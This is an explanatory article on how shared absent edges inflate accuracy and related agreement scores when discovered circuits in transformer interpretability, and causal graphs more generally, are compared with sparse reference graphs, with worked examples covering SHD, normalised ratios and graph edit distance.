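# How true negatives inflate agreement scores for sparse causal graphs in interpretability

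## Circuits as sparse graphs, and the four counts behind every score

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. A common form of explanation is the circuit, a small graph whose nodes are parts of the network and whose arrows show which parts affect which others while the network carries out one behaviour. Several automated methods now produce candidate circuits. Researchers test such a method by comparing the graph it outputs (the discovered graph) with a graph they take as correct (the reference graph), and they usually express the agreement as a single number. Almost all possible arrows are absent from both graphs, so a score that gives credit for every shared absence can be high even if the discovered graph has no arrows.

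### Causal graphs and adjacency matrices

A causal graph shows what directly affects what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. The gas level depends on the knob and on whether the gas is connected. The flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame and on whether the meat is on the grill. The graph has seven variables and six arrows. It is directed because each arrow runs from a cause to an effect, and acyclic because following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. Graphs with both properties are called directed acyclic graphs, or DAGs.

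An arrow in such a graph can be tested by intervention. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving the rest of the system alone. For example, someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match has intervened on the flame. An arrow from X to Y means that intervening on X can still change Y when all the other variables are held at some fixed values. A missing arrow is also informative. The grill's graph has no arrow from the knob to the meat, which means that the knob affects the meat only through the gas and the flame. When two graphs lack the same arrow, that is therefore real agreement between them, and these shared absences cause trouble because there are so many.

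The same information fits into a square table, the adjacency matrix, with one row and one column for each variable. A 1 means that an arrow runs from the row's variable to the column's variable, and a 0 means that none does. If causes stand before their effects in the list, every arrow runs forward, and only the cells above the diagonal are open:

| | Connected | Knob | Gas level | Igniter | Flame | Meat on | Cooked |
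|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knob | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gas level | – | – | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Igniter | – | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flame | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| Meat on | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Cooked | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

With n variables in a fixed order, there are n(n − 1)/2 open cells, here 21. Each open cell is a candidate edge (an edge is an arrow or connection in a graph), and N is the number of candidate edges. Density is the share of candidate edges present in a graph. The grill's density is 6/21, or 29%, far higher than is usual in interpretability.

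### How a transformer becomes a graph

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. These components communicate through a running sum called the residual stream: each takes the current sum as its input and adds its own output to it. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write out what this implies for the i-th layer:

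y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_{i−1})

Here y_0 is the encoded input text, y_1 to y_{i−1} are the outputs of the earlier layers, and f_i is layer i's computation. Since every earlier output is a term in the sum, each layer connects directly to every later one. All the connections run forward, so the graph is a DAG.

Researchers choose what counts as a node. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used attention heads and MLPs as nodes, and gave each head three separate inputs (the query, key and value, which together determine where the head attends and what it copies). Their graph has since become standard, according to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026).

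The size of this graph follows from a formula that Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, set out for a model with B blocks and H heads in each. Number the blocks from zero. Block i can draw on (H + 1)i + 1 earlier sources: the input, plus H heads and one MLP from every block before it. Each of its heads has three edges from each of those sources. Its MLP has one edge from each source and one more from each head in its own block. At the end, the model's output has one edge from every component and one from the input. Adding these up gives

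N = (H + 1)B + 1 + Σ { 3H[(H + 1)i + 1] + (H + 1)i + 1 + H }, summed over i = 0, …, B − 1.

GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI language model used in much of this research, has 12 blocks of 12 heads. Including the input and output, its graph has 158 nodes, and the formula gives 32,491 edges. A model with 24 such blocks would have 134,245 edges, about four times as many for twice the depth. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, as in n(n − 1)/2, because each new component can connect to all the components already there.

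Finer graphs are much larger still. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node for each position in the prompt. GPT-2 Small then has on average about 590,000 edges on one standard task, and Meta's Llama-3-8B has more than 25 million. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that if single neurons are the nodes, the number of edges can pass a billion even for a fairly small language model.

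### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of this computation graph that carries out one behaviour. To find it, researchers alter connections and observe the effect on the output. For example, Conmy and colleagues study a behaviour called Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 Small reads "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and continues with 18 or a higher number. The researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, a near copy that no longer favours the later years, and stores every component's output. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, but replaces the normal value on one edge with the stored one. If the output probabilities change by more than a chosen threshold, the edge stays; otherwise, the researcher deletes it. The ACDC algorithm automates this test, going edge by edge from the output back to the input. Because this takes very many runs of a large model, some later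 methods estimate the effects of all edges at once from gradients, and others train an adjustable mask over the edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the common pattern as scoring or masking every edge, selecting a sparse subgraph, and validating it by patching or ablation (replacing or disabling activations).

The resulting subgraphs are small. For Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. In CodeLlama-13B, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits that used around 1,500 of the model's 3.88 million edges, or 0.04%, and matched the full model on a task about Boolean expressions. Wei and colleagues' circuits for speech models kept between 0.3% and 7% of the edges.

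Part of this sparsity is built into the search. Bhaskar and colleagues, for instance, define circuit discovery as matching the full model's output while removing at least a set share of its edges, which rules out a dense answer. But the small circuits do reproduce the behaviour, which they could not do if the computation needed most of the graph. Density should also fall as models grow if each component in a circuit depends on only a few others, because the circuit's edges then increase in proportion to the number of nodes, while the candidate edges increase with the square of that number.

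Some circuits are less sparse. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), a search through three 10-layer transformers kept about 20% of the candidate edges, and the resulting circuits reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for the full networks. At that density, shared absences are still the large majority, but they outnumber the other counts by much less.

### Where reference graphs come from

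For ordinary language models, the only reference graphs available come from people tracing a behaviour by hand. The best known is for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a model reads that John and Mary went to a store and that Mary gave a bottle of milk to someone, and it has to continue with "John". The reference circuit that Conmy and colleagues use for this task in GPT-2 Small has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the total. Hand-traced graphs are the best available accounts, but analysts can include edges that do not matter and miss ones that do.

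Building a model around a known circuit avoids that problem. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows the circuit before searching for it. The resulting models are unusual because most of their weights and activations are zero. For *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to follow the same circuits with more natural weights. Their training penalises the model whenever an intervention on a component outside the intended circuit changes the output. The collection contains 86 small models, 85 based on Tracr circuits and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Tan and colleagues evaluated on 16 models of this kind, and the median reference circuit contained 5.7% of the edges.

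Causal discovery, the older field that infers causal graphs from measurements, gets its reference graphs from simulated data. The researcher writes down a DAG, generates data from it, and gives the algorithm only the data. Petersen (2025) observes in *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* that researchers typically test new algorithms on simulations and a few real datasets with known mechanisms. Circuit discovery is similar enough to causal discovery that the two fields can use the same scores. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) treats circuit discovery as learning a DAG whose nodes are model components, and likens the usual edge-testing methods to causal-discovery algorithms that test possible edges for dependence and keep the strong ones.

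### The four counts

A reference graph specifies which candidate edges are in the circuit. Comparing its adjacency matrix with that of the proposed graph sorts the candidates into four groups, according to whether each edge appears in both graphs, only the reference, only the proposal, or neither.

| | In the reference graph | Not in the reference graph |
|---|---|---|
| In the discovered graph | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
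| Not in the discovered graph | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Suppose someone studying the grill proposes five arrows. Four are correct, and one wrongly runs straight from the igniter to the cooked meat, so TP = 4 and FP = 1. Two real arrows are missing, so FN = 2. The remaining 14 candidates are absent from both graphs, so TN = 14. The four counts always add up to N. The density of the reference graph is (TP + FN)/N, and that of the discovered graph is (TP + FP)/N.

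Of the four counts, TN depends most on choices unrelated to the quality of the discovered graph. The grill has 21 candidate edges if the evaluator takes the order of the variables as given, and 42 if the evaluator counts every ordered pair. The extra 21 edges all run backwards and appear in neither graph, so TN rises from 14 to 35 while TP, FP and FN stay the same. Evaluators make similar choices in practice. For example, the INTERPBENCH evaluation changes N by removing some edges and merging each head's query, key and value connections into one before making any comparison.

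### A worked example

This example uses a model with 40 components in a fixed order, in which any component can affect any later one. The number of candidate edges is N = 40 × 39/2 = 780. The reference circuit has 20 edges, a density of 2.6%, which is within the range of the real circuits above. In real transformers, heads in the same block do not feed one another, which lowers the number of candidate edges, and each head has three inputs, which raises it. The example leaves out both details to keep the arithmetic easy to check.

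Four discovered graphs illustrate how a method might behave. Two are trivial, the empty graph with no edges and the complete graph with all 780. A cautious method outputs 8 edges, 6 of them correct, and a broad method outputs 40, 15 of them correct. The last row of the table represents guessing, with 20 edges placed at random. Each has a 20/780 chance of being in the reference circuit, so the expected number of true positives is 20 × 20/780, or about 0.5.

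| Discovered graph | Edges | TP | FP | FN | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 760 |
| Cautious | 8 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 758 |
| Broad | 40 | 15 | 25 | 5 | 735 |
| Complete | 780 | 20 | 760 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 random edges (expected) | 20 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 740.5 |

In about 59% of such random draws, not one of the 20 edges is correct.

The last column hardly changes between the empty graph, the cautious graph and the broad one. The reference circuit lacks 760 of the candidate edges, so TN is always 760 minus the number of false positives, and a method that outputs few edges can't have many false positives. If all 8 of the cautious method's edges had been wrong, TN would still have been 752. The calculation doesn't use the number of correct edges, which is why random guessing, with half a correct edge on average, has more true negatives than the broad graph, which found 15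 of the 20.

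## Accuracy: why the empty graph scores well

Accuracy is the share of candidate edges on which the discovered graph and the reference graph agree:

accuracy = (TP + TN)/N

The Hamming distance between two adjacency matrices is the number of cells in which they differ. Dividing it by N gives the normalised Hamming distance, (FP + FN)/N, which is one minus accuracy if both scores use the same candidate edges. Causal-discovery papers still report this distance. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026), for example, divides by the number of possible edges to account for graph size.

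Both scores count a true negative as much as a true positive, so when the reference graph is sparse, true negatives make up almost the whole score.

### What the empty graph scores

If the reference graph has E edges, the empty graph misses all of them and is right about the other N − E candidates. Its accuracy is therefore 1 − E/N, or one minus the density of the reference graph.

Now add edges to the empty graph one at a time. A correct edge turns a false negative into a true positive and raises the number of agreements by one. A wrong edge turns a true negative into a false positive and lowers the number by one. So for any discovered graph,

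accuracy = 1 − E/N + (TP − FP)/N.

A graph with edges scores higher than the empty graph only if TP is greater than FP, which means that its precision, the share of its edges that are correct, must exceed one half. This threshold is the same at every density and does not depend on how much of the circuit the method found.

In the worked example, with 780 candidate edges and 20 edges in the reference circuit, the scores are:

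| Discovered graph | TP | FP | TP − FP | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 97.4% |
| Cautious | 6 | 2 | +4 | 75% | 97.9% |
| Broad | 15 | 25 | −10 | 37.5% | 96.2% |
| 20 random edges (expected) | 0.5 | 19.5 | −19 | 2.6% | 95.0% |
| Complete | 20 | 760 | −740 | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The broad graph contains three quarters of the circuit but scores lower than the empty graph, because its 25 wrong edges outnumber its 15 correct ones. Its edges are still correct about 15 times as often as random ones. A researcher who used it as a shortlist would check 40 edges instead of 780 and find 15 of the 20 in the circuit. Accuracy gives a wrong edge the same weight as a missed one, so a method maximises its expected score by including only edges that are more likely than not to be correct. If no edge meets that condition, the empty graph has the highest expected score.

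The empty graph gets similar scores against real circuits. It would score 96.8% against the hand-traced circuit for indirect object identification, which has 1,041 of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges, and 94.3% against a reference circuit with 5.7% of the edges, the median in Tan and colleagues' evaluation.

### Empty and near-empty graphs in published results

*On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2024) illustrates the half-precision rule. Researchers asked language models whether each variable in a known graph causes each other variable, and assembled the answers into a graph. One reference graph, about car insurance risks, has 27 variables and 52 edges. Accuracy was calculated over all 27 × 27 = 729 cells of the matrix, so an empty graph would score 92.9%. No model reached that score. The most accurate, Llama3-8b-Instruct, scored 88.8%, with 17 of its 64 proposed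 edges correct. GPT-4o found 35 of the 52 real edges, about twice as many as Llama3-8b-Instruct, but it proposed 153 edges and scored 81.5%.

The rule also holds for the same study's Arctic sea ice graph, which is much denser, with edges in 46 of 144 cells. The empty graph would score 68.1% here. GPT-4o proposed 29 correct edges and 27 wrong ones and scored 69.4%, getting only two more cells right than the empty graph. Llama3-8b-Instruct proposed only nine edges, all correct, and scored 74.3%.

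Methods sometimes return an empty graph. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (2021) compared methods that look for time series whose past helps to predict other series. On simulated populations of predators and prey, a neural-network method called TCDF found only links from each series to itself, which the evaluation ignored. Its accuracy was still 83.2%, slightly higher than the 82.5% of another method, cMLP, which had found much of the structure. Balanced accuracy averages the success rate on present edges with the success rate on absent ones, so an empty graph scores 50%. TCDF's balanced accuracy was 50.0%, and cMLP's was 83.4%. On simulated brain-imaging data in the same paper, the method with the highest accuracy (91.0%) had a balanced accuracy of only 51.3%.

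Such figures are easier to judge against a guessing baseline. In *Directed Information Graphs*, Quinn, Kiyavash and Coleman (2012) tried to infer which news organisations influenced which Twitter users from the timing of their posts. The experiment used tweets from late 2013, so it postdates the paper's first version. It covered 16 news accounts and 48 users, giving 768 candidate edges. An edge counted as real if the user had retweeted at least five of the source's posts on certain topics and those retweets made up at least 15% of the user's posts on those topics.

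The algorithms were 94% to 95% accurate. The baseline, which was given the number of sources each user had and guessed which ones, was 86% accurate. Quinn and colleagues attribute this to sparsity, since a baseline that picks the wrong source for a user with only one still classifies 14 of the 16 candidates correctly. An empty graph would have come closer to the algorithms, with an accuracy of about 92%, because users had 1.3 sources on average, a density of about 8%. The algorithms were far better than either baseline, but accuracy hardly shows it. Their precision was between 70% and 100%, compared with 9% for the guesses.

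When the reference graph is dense, the trivial baseline to check is the complete graph, whose accuracy equals the density. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (Mazaheri, Gordon et al., 2023) plots this baseline next to its results on random graphs with seven variables. Two standard algorithms, PC and FCI, returned roughly 14 to 20 of the 21 possible edges regardless of how many were real. Their accuracy improved on denser graphs mainly because those graphs were more like what the algorithms returned anyway. On sparse graphs, the complete graph is too easy to beat. At a density of 10% it scores 10%, while the empty graph scores 90%. A method should have to score higher than both.

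### How the choice of candidate edges moves the score

An evaluator can raise every score in the worked example by increasing N, without changing the circuit or the discovered graphs. Counting edges in both directions doubles N to 1,560, and also counting an edge from each component to itself brings it to 1,600. Adding 360 components that play no part in the behaviour has a larger effect, since the model then has 400 components and N = 400 × 399/2 = 79,800.

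| Candidate edges | N | Empty | Cautious | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward edges only | 780 | 97.44% | 97.95% | 96.15% |
| Both directions | 1,560 | 98.72% | 98.97% | 98.08% |
| Both directions and self-loops | 1,600 | 98.75% | 99.00% | 98.13% |
| Forward edges, 400 components | 79,800 | 99.975% | 99.980% | 99.962% |

Each added candidate edge counts as another true negative. In the padded model, 20 edges placed at random would score 99.95%, although the expected number of correct edges is only 0.005. The ranking of the graphs never changes, because each row divides the same error counts by a different N. But the gap between the cautious graph and the broad one shrinks from 1.8 percentage points to less than 0.02. Accuracies from evaluations with different candidate sets are therefore not comparable. Averaging accuracy over several tasks has the same problem, because a given difference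 in errors changes accuracy much less on a large model than on a small one.

Backward edges are the easiest to rule out in a transformer, because information flows in one direction. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* fixes the entries for these edges at zero before fitting. A score that counted those entries would credit the method for results it did not infer from data. The paper's evaluation avoids this by counting errors without dividing by N. In time-series work, whether to score self-loops is a separate decision, because a variable's past often does predict its future. The 2021 Granger-causality study left them out because they are usually the easiest links to infer.

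Idle components are harder to deal with because researchers often don't know in advance which ones are idle. The choice of nodes also changes N, even if the underlying mechanism is the same. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, points out that a circuit can be defined by its nodes instead of its edges.

A single paper can use two candidate sets. *MaSCoD* (2026), a system in which several language-model agents propose causal graphs, excludes self-loops when it computes precision and recall but divides the Hamming distance by n², which counts them. One minus this normalized distance is therefore slightly higher than accuracy over the candidate edges used for precision and recall.

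### The Child network

Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues (2024) noticed the empty graph's advantage while evaluating their method in *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models*, which asks GPT-4 which variables each variable affects. One of their test graphs, Child, describes congenital heart disease in newborns with 20 variables and 25 edges. They divide the Hamming distance by all 20² = 400 cells, so predicting no edges gives 25/400 = 0.0625. They note that this is lower than the distance of every method they tested.

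Their appendix lists one exception, a version of their own method at 0.055, but several of the printed distances do not fit a denominator of 400. Recomputing the distances from the printed precision and recall gives two exceptions, both versions of the GPT-4 method with added correlations. One proposed 24 edges, 14 of them correct, for a distance of 0.0525, and the other proposed about 29, 17 of them correct, for a distance of about 0.05. These are also the only entries for Child with a precision above one half, as the rule requires. The best statistical algorithm, GES with 10,000 data samples, found 21 of the 25 real edges but also proposed 26 wrong ones, so its distance of 0.075 is worse than the empty graph's.

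The figure of 0.0625 depends on the denominator. Excluding self-loops leaves 380 ordered pairs and raises the empty graph's distance to 0.066. *Multi-Agent Causal Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2024) defines the distance over unordered pairs, which gives Child 190 candidate pairs and the empty graph a distance of 0.132, more than twice the original figure. Using unordered pairs also changes what counts as an error, because a reversed arrow still joins the right two variables.

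The word "accuracy" also needs care because it doesn't always include true negatives. In the appendix table for Child, the graph with 14 correct edges out of 24 has an accuracy of 0.40. This matches TP/(TP + FP + FN), or 14/35, which leaves out true negatives. Including them would raise the accuracy to 0.9475.

### Dividing by an all-wrong graph

To correct for sparsity, Jiralerspong and colleagues adopt a ratio from earlier work by Kıcıman and colleagues. They divide a graph's Hamming distance by the distance of an imaginary graph that has the same number of edges, all of them wrong. If the discovered graph has P edges, the imaginary one makes P + E errors, because it adds P wrong edges and misses all E real ones:

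ratio = (FP + FN)/(P + E)

A lower ratio is better. N appears in both distances and cancels, so self-loops, backward edges and idle components no longer affect the result. The empty graph makes E errors out of a possible E, so its ratio is 1, the worst value. Since P + E = 2TP + FP + FN, the ratio equals one minus F1, a widely used score that combines precision with the share of real edges found.

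The choice of imaginary graph is important. *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026) uses a similar ratio, but its all-wrong graph has as many edges as the reference graph, whatever the method outputs. The denominator is then always 2E. The two versions give very different results on the worked example:

| Discovered graph | Errors | Ratio with P + E | Ratio with 2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 20 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
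| Cautious | 16 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Broad | 30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 20 random edges (expected) | 39 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Complete | 760 | 0.95 | 19.00 |

With P + E in the denominator, the broad graph scores better than the cautious one, and both score much better than the trivial answers. The Arctic sea ice results change in the same way, with a ratio of 0.43 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for the nine-edge graph. With 2E, the denominator is constant for a given reference graph, so the ranking is the same as for accuracy, and the empty graph again scores better than the broad one. *Causal Ensemble Agent* correctly treats any value below 1 as closer to the truth than a completely incorrect graph with the right number of edges, but an empty graph always gets 0.5. The method's averages on five standard networks are between 0.05 and 0.21, well below the empty graph's score.

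*CausalCompass* (2026), a benchmark for time series, divides a related count of errors by the number of real edges, to avoid "excessively small metric values". This makes the numbers easier to read and stops padding from shrinking them, but it doesn't change the ranking, with the empty graph at 1 and the broad graph at 1.5. The *Schema-Guided* paper instead divides the method's distance by that of the PC algorithm. An empty graph would get a ratio below 1 there whenever PC's precision was under one half.

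Even the P + E version has a weak comparison graph, one that is worse than chance. One correct edge brings a graph below 1, and in the worked example 20 random edges average 0.97. For large outputs the comparison graph may not exist. In the 2024 study of language models, one network has four variables and five edges, and some models proposed 12 edges. The all-wrong graph would then have 17 errors in a matrix of 16 cells, and the paper lists a baseline distance of 1.0625 (17/16).

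### When a shared absence is information

Two further scores concern absent edges directly. Specificity, TN/(TN + FP), is the share of absent edges that the method leaves out. It is 100% for the empty graph, 99.7% for the cautious graph and 96.7% for the broad one, and 20 random edges get 97.4%. It therefore penalises only the edges a method proposes, and proposing none is a perfect strategy. (Circuit researchers also use the word in another sense. In *MechRL* (2026), a circuit passes the specificity test if a random subgraph of the same size fails to reproduce the behaviour.)

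Negative predictive value, TN/(TN + FN), is the share of omitted edges that are truly absent. It is 97.4% for the empty graph, 98.2% for the cautious graph and 99.3% for the broad one. Comparing the error rate among omitted edges with the density makes the difference between the graphs clearer. An edge that the empty graph omits has a 2.6% chance of being in the circuit, the same as any candidate edge. For an edge that the broad graph omits, the chance is 5/740, or 0.7%, so the broad graph's omissions carry information.

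When two graphs both omit an edge, that agreement usually provides very little information. If each of the 780 candidate edges has a 20/780 chance of being in the circuit, learning that an edge is present provides 5.3 bits of information, compared with 0.04 bits for learning that it is absent. Accuracy gives equal weight to agreement on either. A shared absence is more informative when the edge had a serious chance of being in the circuit and the method could have reported it.

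Some methods do test whether an edge is absent. The algorithm of Mazaheri and colleagues starts from a complete graph and removes an edge only when it finds evidence that the two variables are not directly connected. In standard causal discovery, that evidence is a set of other variables that, once known, makes the two independent, which the paper calls a witness for the missing edge. Likewise, in the graphs of Quinn and colleagues, a missing arrow means that one process's past does not help predict another once the rest of the network is known.

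Absent edges matter most when they are the point of the explanation. Suppose a researcher claims that a loan-scoring network does not use an applicant's postcode. An evaluator can check this by comparing the two graphs only on the edges that could carry the postcode towards the decision. The absence of a direct edge would not be enough, because the postcode could still affect the decision by an indirect route. The claim holds only if every such route is broken, so a single missed edge can make it false. Yet with the 780 candidate edges of the worked example, that missed edge would lower the overall accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points.

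## Structural Hamming distance and graph edit distance

Many evaluations count only the disagreements between two graphs. The usual count is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges one must add, delete or reverse to turn the discovered graph into the reference graph. Wahl and Runge (2025), in *Separation-Based Distance Measures for Causal Graphs*, call SHD the most commonly used metric for comparing causal graphs and attribute its popularity to its speed and the few lines of code it needs.

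SHD has no term for true negatives, so idle components cannot inflate it. In the worked example, the empty graph has an SHD of 20 whether the model has 780 candidate edges or 79,800. Yet SHD ranks discovered graphs in the same order as accuracy.

### Counting a reversed arrow

Versions of SHD differ mainly in how they count an arrow that joins the right two variables in the wrong direction. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, count the pairs of variables whose edge type differs between the two graphs, so a reversal adds 1. It adds 2 to the Hamming distance between adjacency matrices, because it changes two cells. It adds nothing if only the skeletons (the graphs without arrowheads) are compared.

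Many causal-discovery algorithms cannot determine the direction of every edge from data. They return an equivalence class, which is the set of all DAGs that imply the same independences between variables. The class is drawn as a single graph, in which an edge is undirected if its direction differs among the DAGs. SHD between two such graphs also counts a pair of variables as an error if the edge between them is directed in one graph and undirected in the other.

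Suppose someone draws the gas grill correctly but reverses one arrow, so that it runs from the flame to the gas level. The SHD is 1, the matrix distance is 2 and the skeleton distance is 0. The distance between equivalence classes is 2 because the edge between the igniter and the flame also loses its arrowhead. With the mistaken graph, we could no longer tell from observations alone which of the two affects the other.

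In a transformer the direction of every candidate edge is known, and these versions all give the same number.

### The same ranking as accuracy

With directions fixed, every error is either a false positive or a false negative:

SHD = FP + FN = N(1 − accuracy)

All the discovered graphs in one evaluation have the same N, so a lower SHD always means a higher accuracy. Shared absences raise accuracy and add nothing to SHD, but both metrics rank the graphs in the same order. The half-precision rule therefore applies to SHD too. The cautious graph (6 of 8 edges correct) has an SHD of 16, the empty graph 20, and the broad graph (15 of 40 correct) 30.

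Constantinou (2019), in *Evaluating structure learning algorithms with a balanced scoring function*, reviewed how 137 papers on learning causal and probabilistic graphs scored their results. Of these, 29 used SHD, 47 used another count of structural differences, such as edges added and removed, and only 12 reported precision and recall. About half, 69 papers, relied on a single kind of evaluation.

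To compare the scores, Constantinou drew up hypothetical results for a true graph with 10 variables and 10 arrows, which leaves 35 of the 45 pairs unconnected. Some of them are:

| Learnt graph | TP | FP | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Half the arrows, 5 wrong ones | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Half the arrows, 10 wrong ones | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| All the arrows, 20 wrong ones | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| None of the arrows, 20 wrong ones | 0 | 20 | 30 |
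| Complete, all true arrows the right way round | 10 | 35 | 35 |

Among the imperfect graphs in his table, the empty graph ties for the best score with a graph whose precision is exactly one half. A graph with every true arrow and 20 wrong ones scores twice as badly as the empty graph. This also happens outside hypothetical cases. On the Sachs protein data, a standard real test set, the empty graph has a lower SHD than five discovery algorithms.

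Constantinou objects that an empty graph is useless, because learning one variable's value can never change the graph's prediction for another, and that a complete graph is an equally poor attempt. But SHD gives the empty graph 10 and the complete graph 35, which are simply the numbers of arrows present and absent in the true graph. If the true graph had 35 arrows, the two scores would swap. He concludes that SHD and similar counts merely approximate classification accuracy. If 1% of possible arrows are real, an empty graph is up to 99% accurate by these measures. For circuits, where no arrow can be reversed, the counts correspond exactly to classification accuracy.

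### Edit costs

Graph edit distance is a more general count that also allows changes to the nodes. *EvoOptiGraph* (2026), which uses it to keep a collection of generated optimisation problems varied, gives the standard definition:

GED(G₁, G₂) = min Σ c(oᵢ)

Here o₁, o₂ and so on are edits, each of which inserts, deletes or substitutes a node or an edge, and c(oᵢ) is the cost of edit oᵢ. The minimum is over all sequences of edits that turn G₁ into G₂. Every cost is usually set to 1, as in *EvoOptiGraph*. Leonardi, Orsi and colleagues (2025) consider uniform costs often unrealistic, because two graphs that look alike may work quite differently, so in *GEDAN* they train a neural network to learn the costs.

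Costs also decide how well the empty graph does. Suppose an extra edge costs 1 and a missing edge costs c. If the reference graph has E edges, the empty graph costs cE, and any other graph costs c(E − TP) + FP. The second figure is lower when c × TP is greater than FP, which means that precision must be above 1/(1 + c). The usual threshold of one half comes from setting c to 1. Other values change the result of the worked example:

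| Discovered graph | c = 1 (SHD) | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 20 | 40 | 60 | 760 |
| Cautious | 16 | 30 | 44 | 534 |
| Broad | 30 | 35 | 40 | 215 |
| 20 random edges (expected) | 39 | 58 | 78 | 760 |
| Complete | 760 | 760 | 760 | 760 |

At c = 2 the broad graph overtakes the empty one, and at c = 3 it overtakes the cautious one. At c = 38, the ratio of absent to present edges in the reference circuit, the empty graph, the complete graph and random guessing all receive the same penalty. Constantinou's proposed balanced score is a rescaled version of this last column.

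Constantinou also describes the DAG Dissimilarity Metric, which he and colleagues had used before. It subtracts the number of errors from the number of correct arrows and divides by the number of true arrows, with half credit for a reversed arrow. Without reversals, it equals 1 − (2FN + FP)/E, which is the c = 2 column in another form. In his hypothetical table, it separates the two graphs that tie on SHD: the half-correct graph scores −0.5 and the empty one scores −1.

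None of these costs is correct in general. A researcher who plans to check every proposed edge by hand loses little from an extra edge and a lot from a missing one, so a high c suits that use. Someone who will publish the graph as a finished explanation may prefer c = 1. Unit costs are also a choice, and they favour graphs with few edges.

### When the nodes do not match

The definition takes a minimum because the nodes of one graph must first be matched to the nodes of the other. *Towards Unsupervised Training of Matching-based Graph Edit Distance Solver via Preference-aware GAN* (2025) restates the problem as finding the node matching that leads to the fewest edits. Once the matching is fixed, only counting the edits remains. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025), a benchmark on data structures, uses graphs with a fixed set of nodes, so its evaluation compares the two sets of edges directly.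 With unit costs and known directions, the result is FP + FN, the same as SHD.

The components of two circuits from the same model are already matched, because attention head 3 in layer 5 is the same component in both. Searching for a better matching would hide mistakes. Suppose a method returned 20 edges in the same shape as the reference circuit but between the wrong components, so that the two circuits shared no edges. The SHD would be 40, but the graph edit distance would be 0 if it could match any component with any other without penalty.

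Searching for a matching between nodes is useful when there is no natural correspondence. Two language models trained separately have different heads doing similar jobs. Some methods replace heads and MLPs with learned features, which are patterns of activation, and two separately trained sets of features have no shared numbering either. A low edit distance between such circuits would indicate similar structure, which SHD cannot show because it needs a matching to start from.

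Finding the best matching takes a lot of computation. Two graphs with 10 nodes each have about 3.6 million one-to-one matchings, and two with 40 nodes have about 8 × 10⁴⁷. Leonardi and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *GRAIL* (2025) reports that the exact edit paths needed to train some neural solvers can be obtained only for graphs of about 10 nodes, and that neural solvers transfer poorly from one dataset to another. Attribution graphs and circuits are usually larger than that, so a published edit distance between unmatched circuits will normally be an approximation. A solver that proposes a matching can overstate the distance but never understate it, because its edits do turn one graph into the other. A difference in edit distance between two methods may therefore come partly from the solver.

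*Circuit-Diff* (2026) avoids the search by giving both graphs the same nodes. The study edits a fact in Google's Gemma-2-2B and compares attribution graphs from before and after the edit. These graphs show how learned features affect one another on a single prompt. Both use the same set of 426,000 features, trained on the original model, so the comparison needs no edit distance. The features may describe the edited model less well, so the study also builds a graph of each model with features fine-tuned on the edited model. This second graph of the unedited model shows how much of the difference comes from the features alone.

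### Dividing by the size of the graphs

Constantinou points out that an SHD of 10 may be good for a graph of 100 variables and poor for a graph of 10. Researchers therefore usually normalise SHD before averaging it over several graphs. Dividing by N gives one minus accuracy, which again depends on the number of true negatives. Constantinou, comparing 373 graphs that 14 algorithms had produced for six networks, instead divided each SHD by the largest one that any algorithm got for the same network. A graph's score then depends on which other graphs are in the comparison. In the worked example, the empty graph's normalised distance is 0.51 if the largest SHD comes from random guessing, and 0.03 if it comes from the complete graph.

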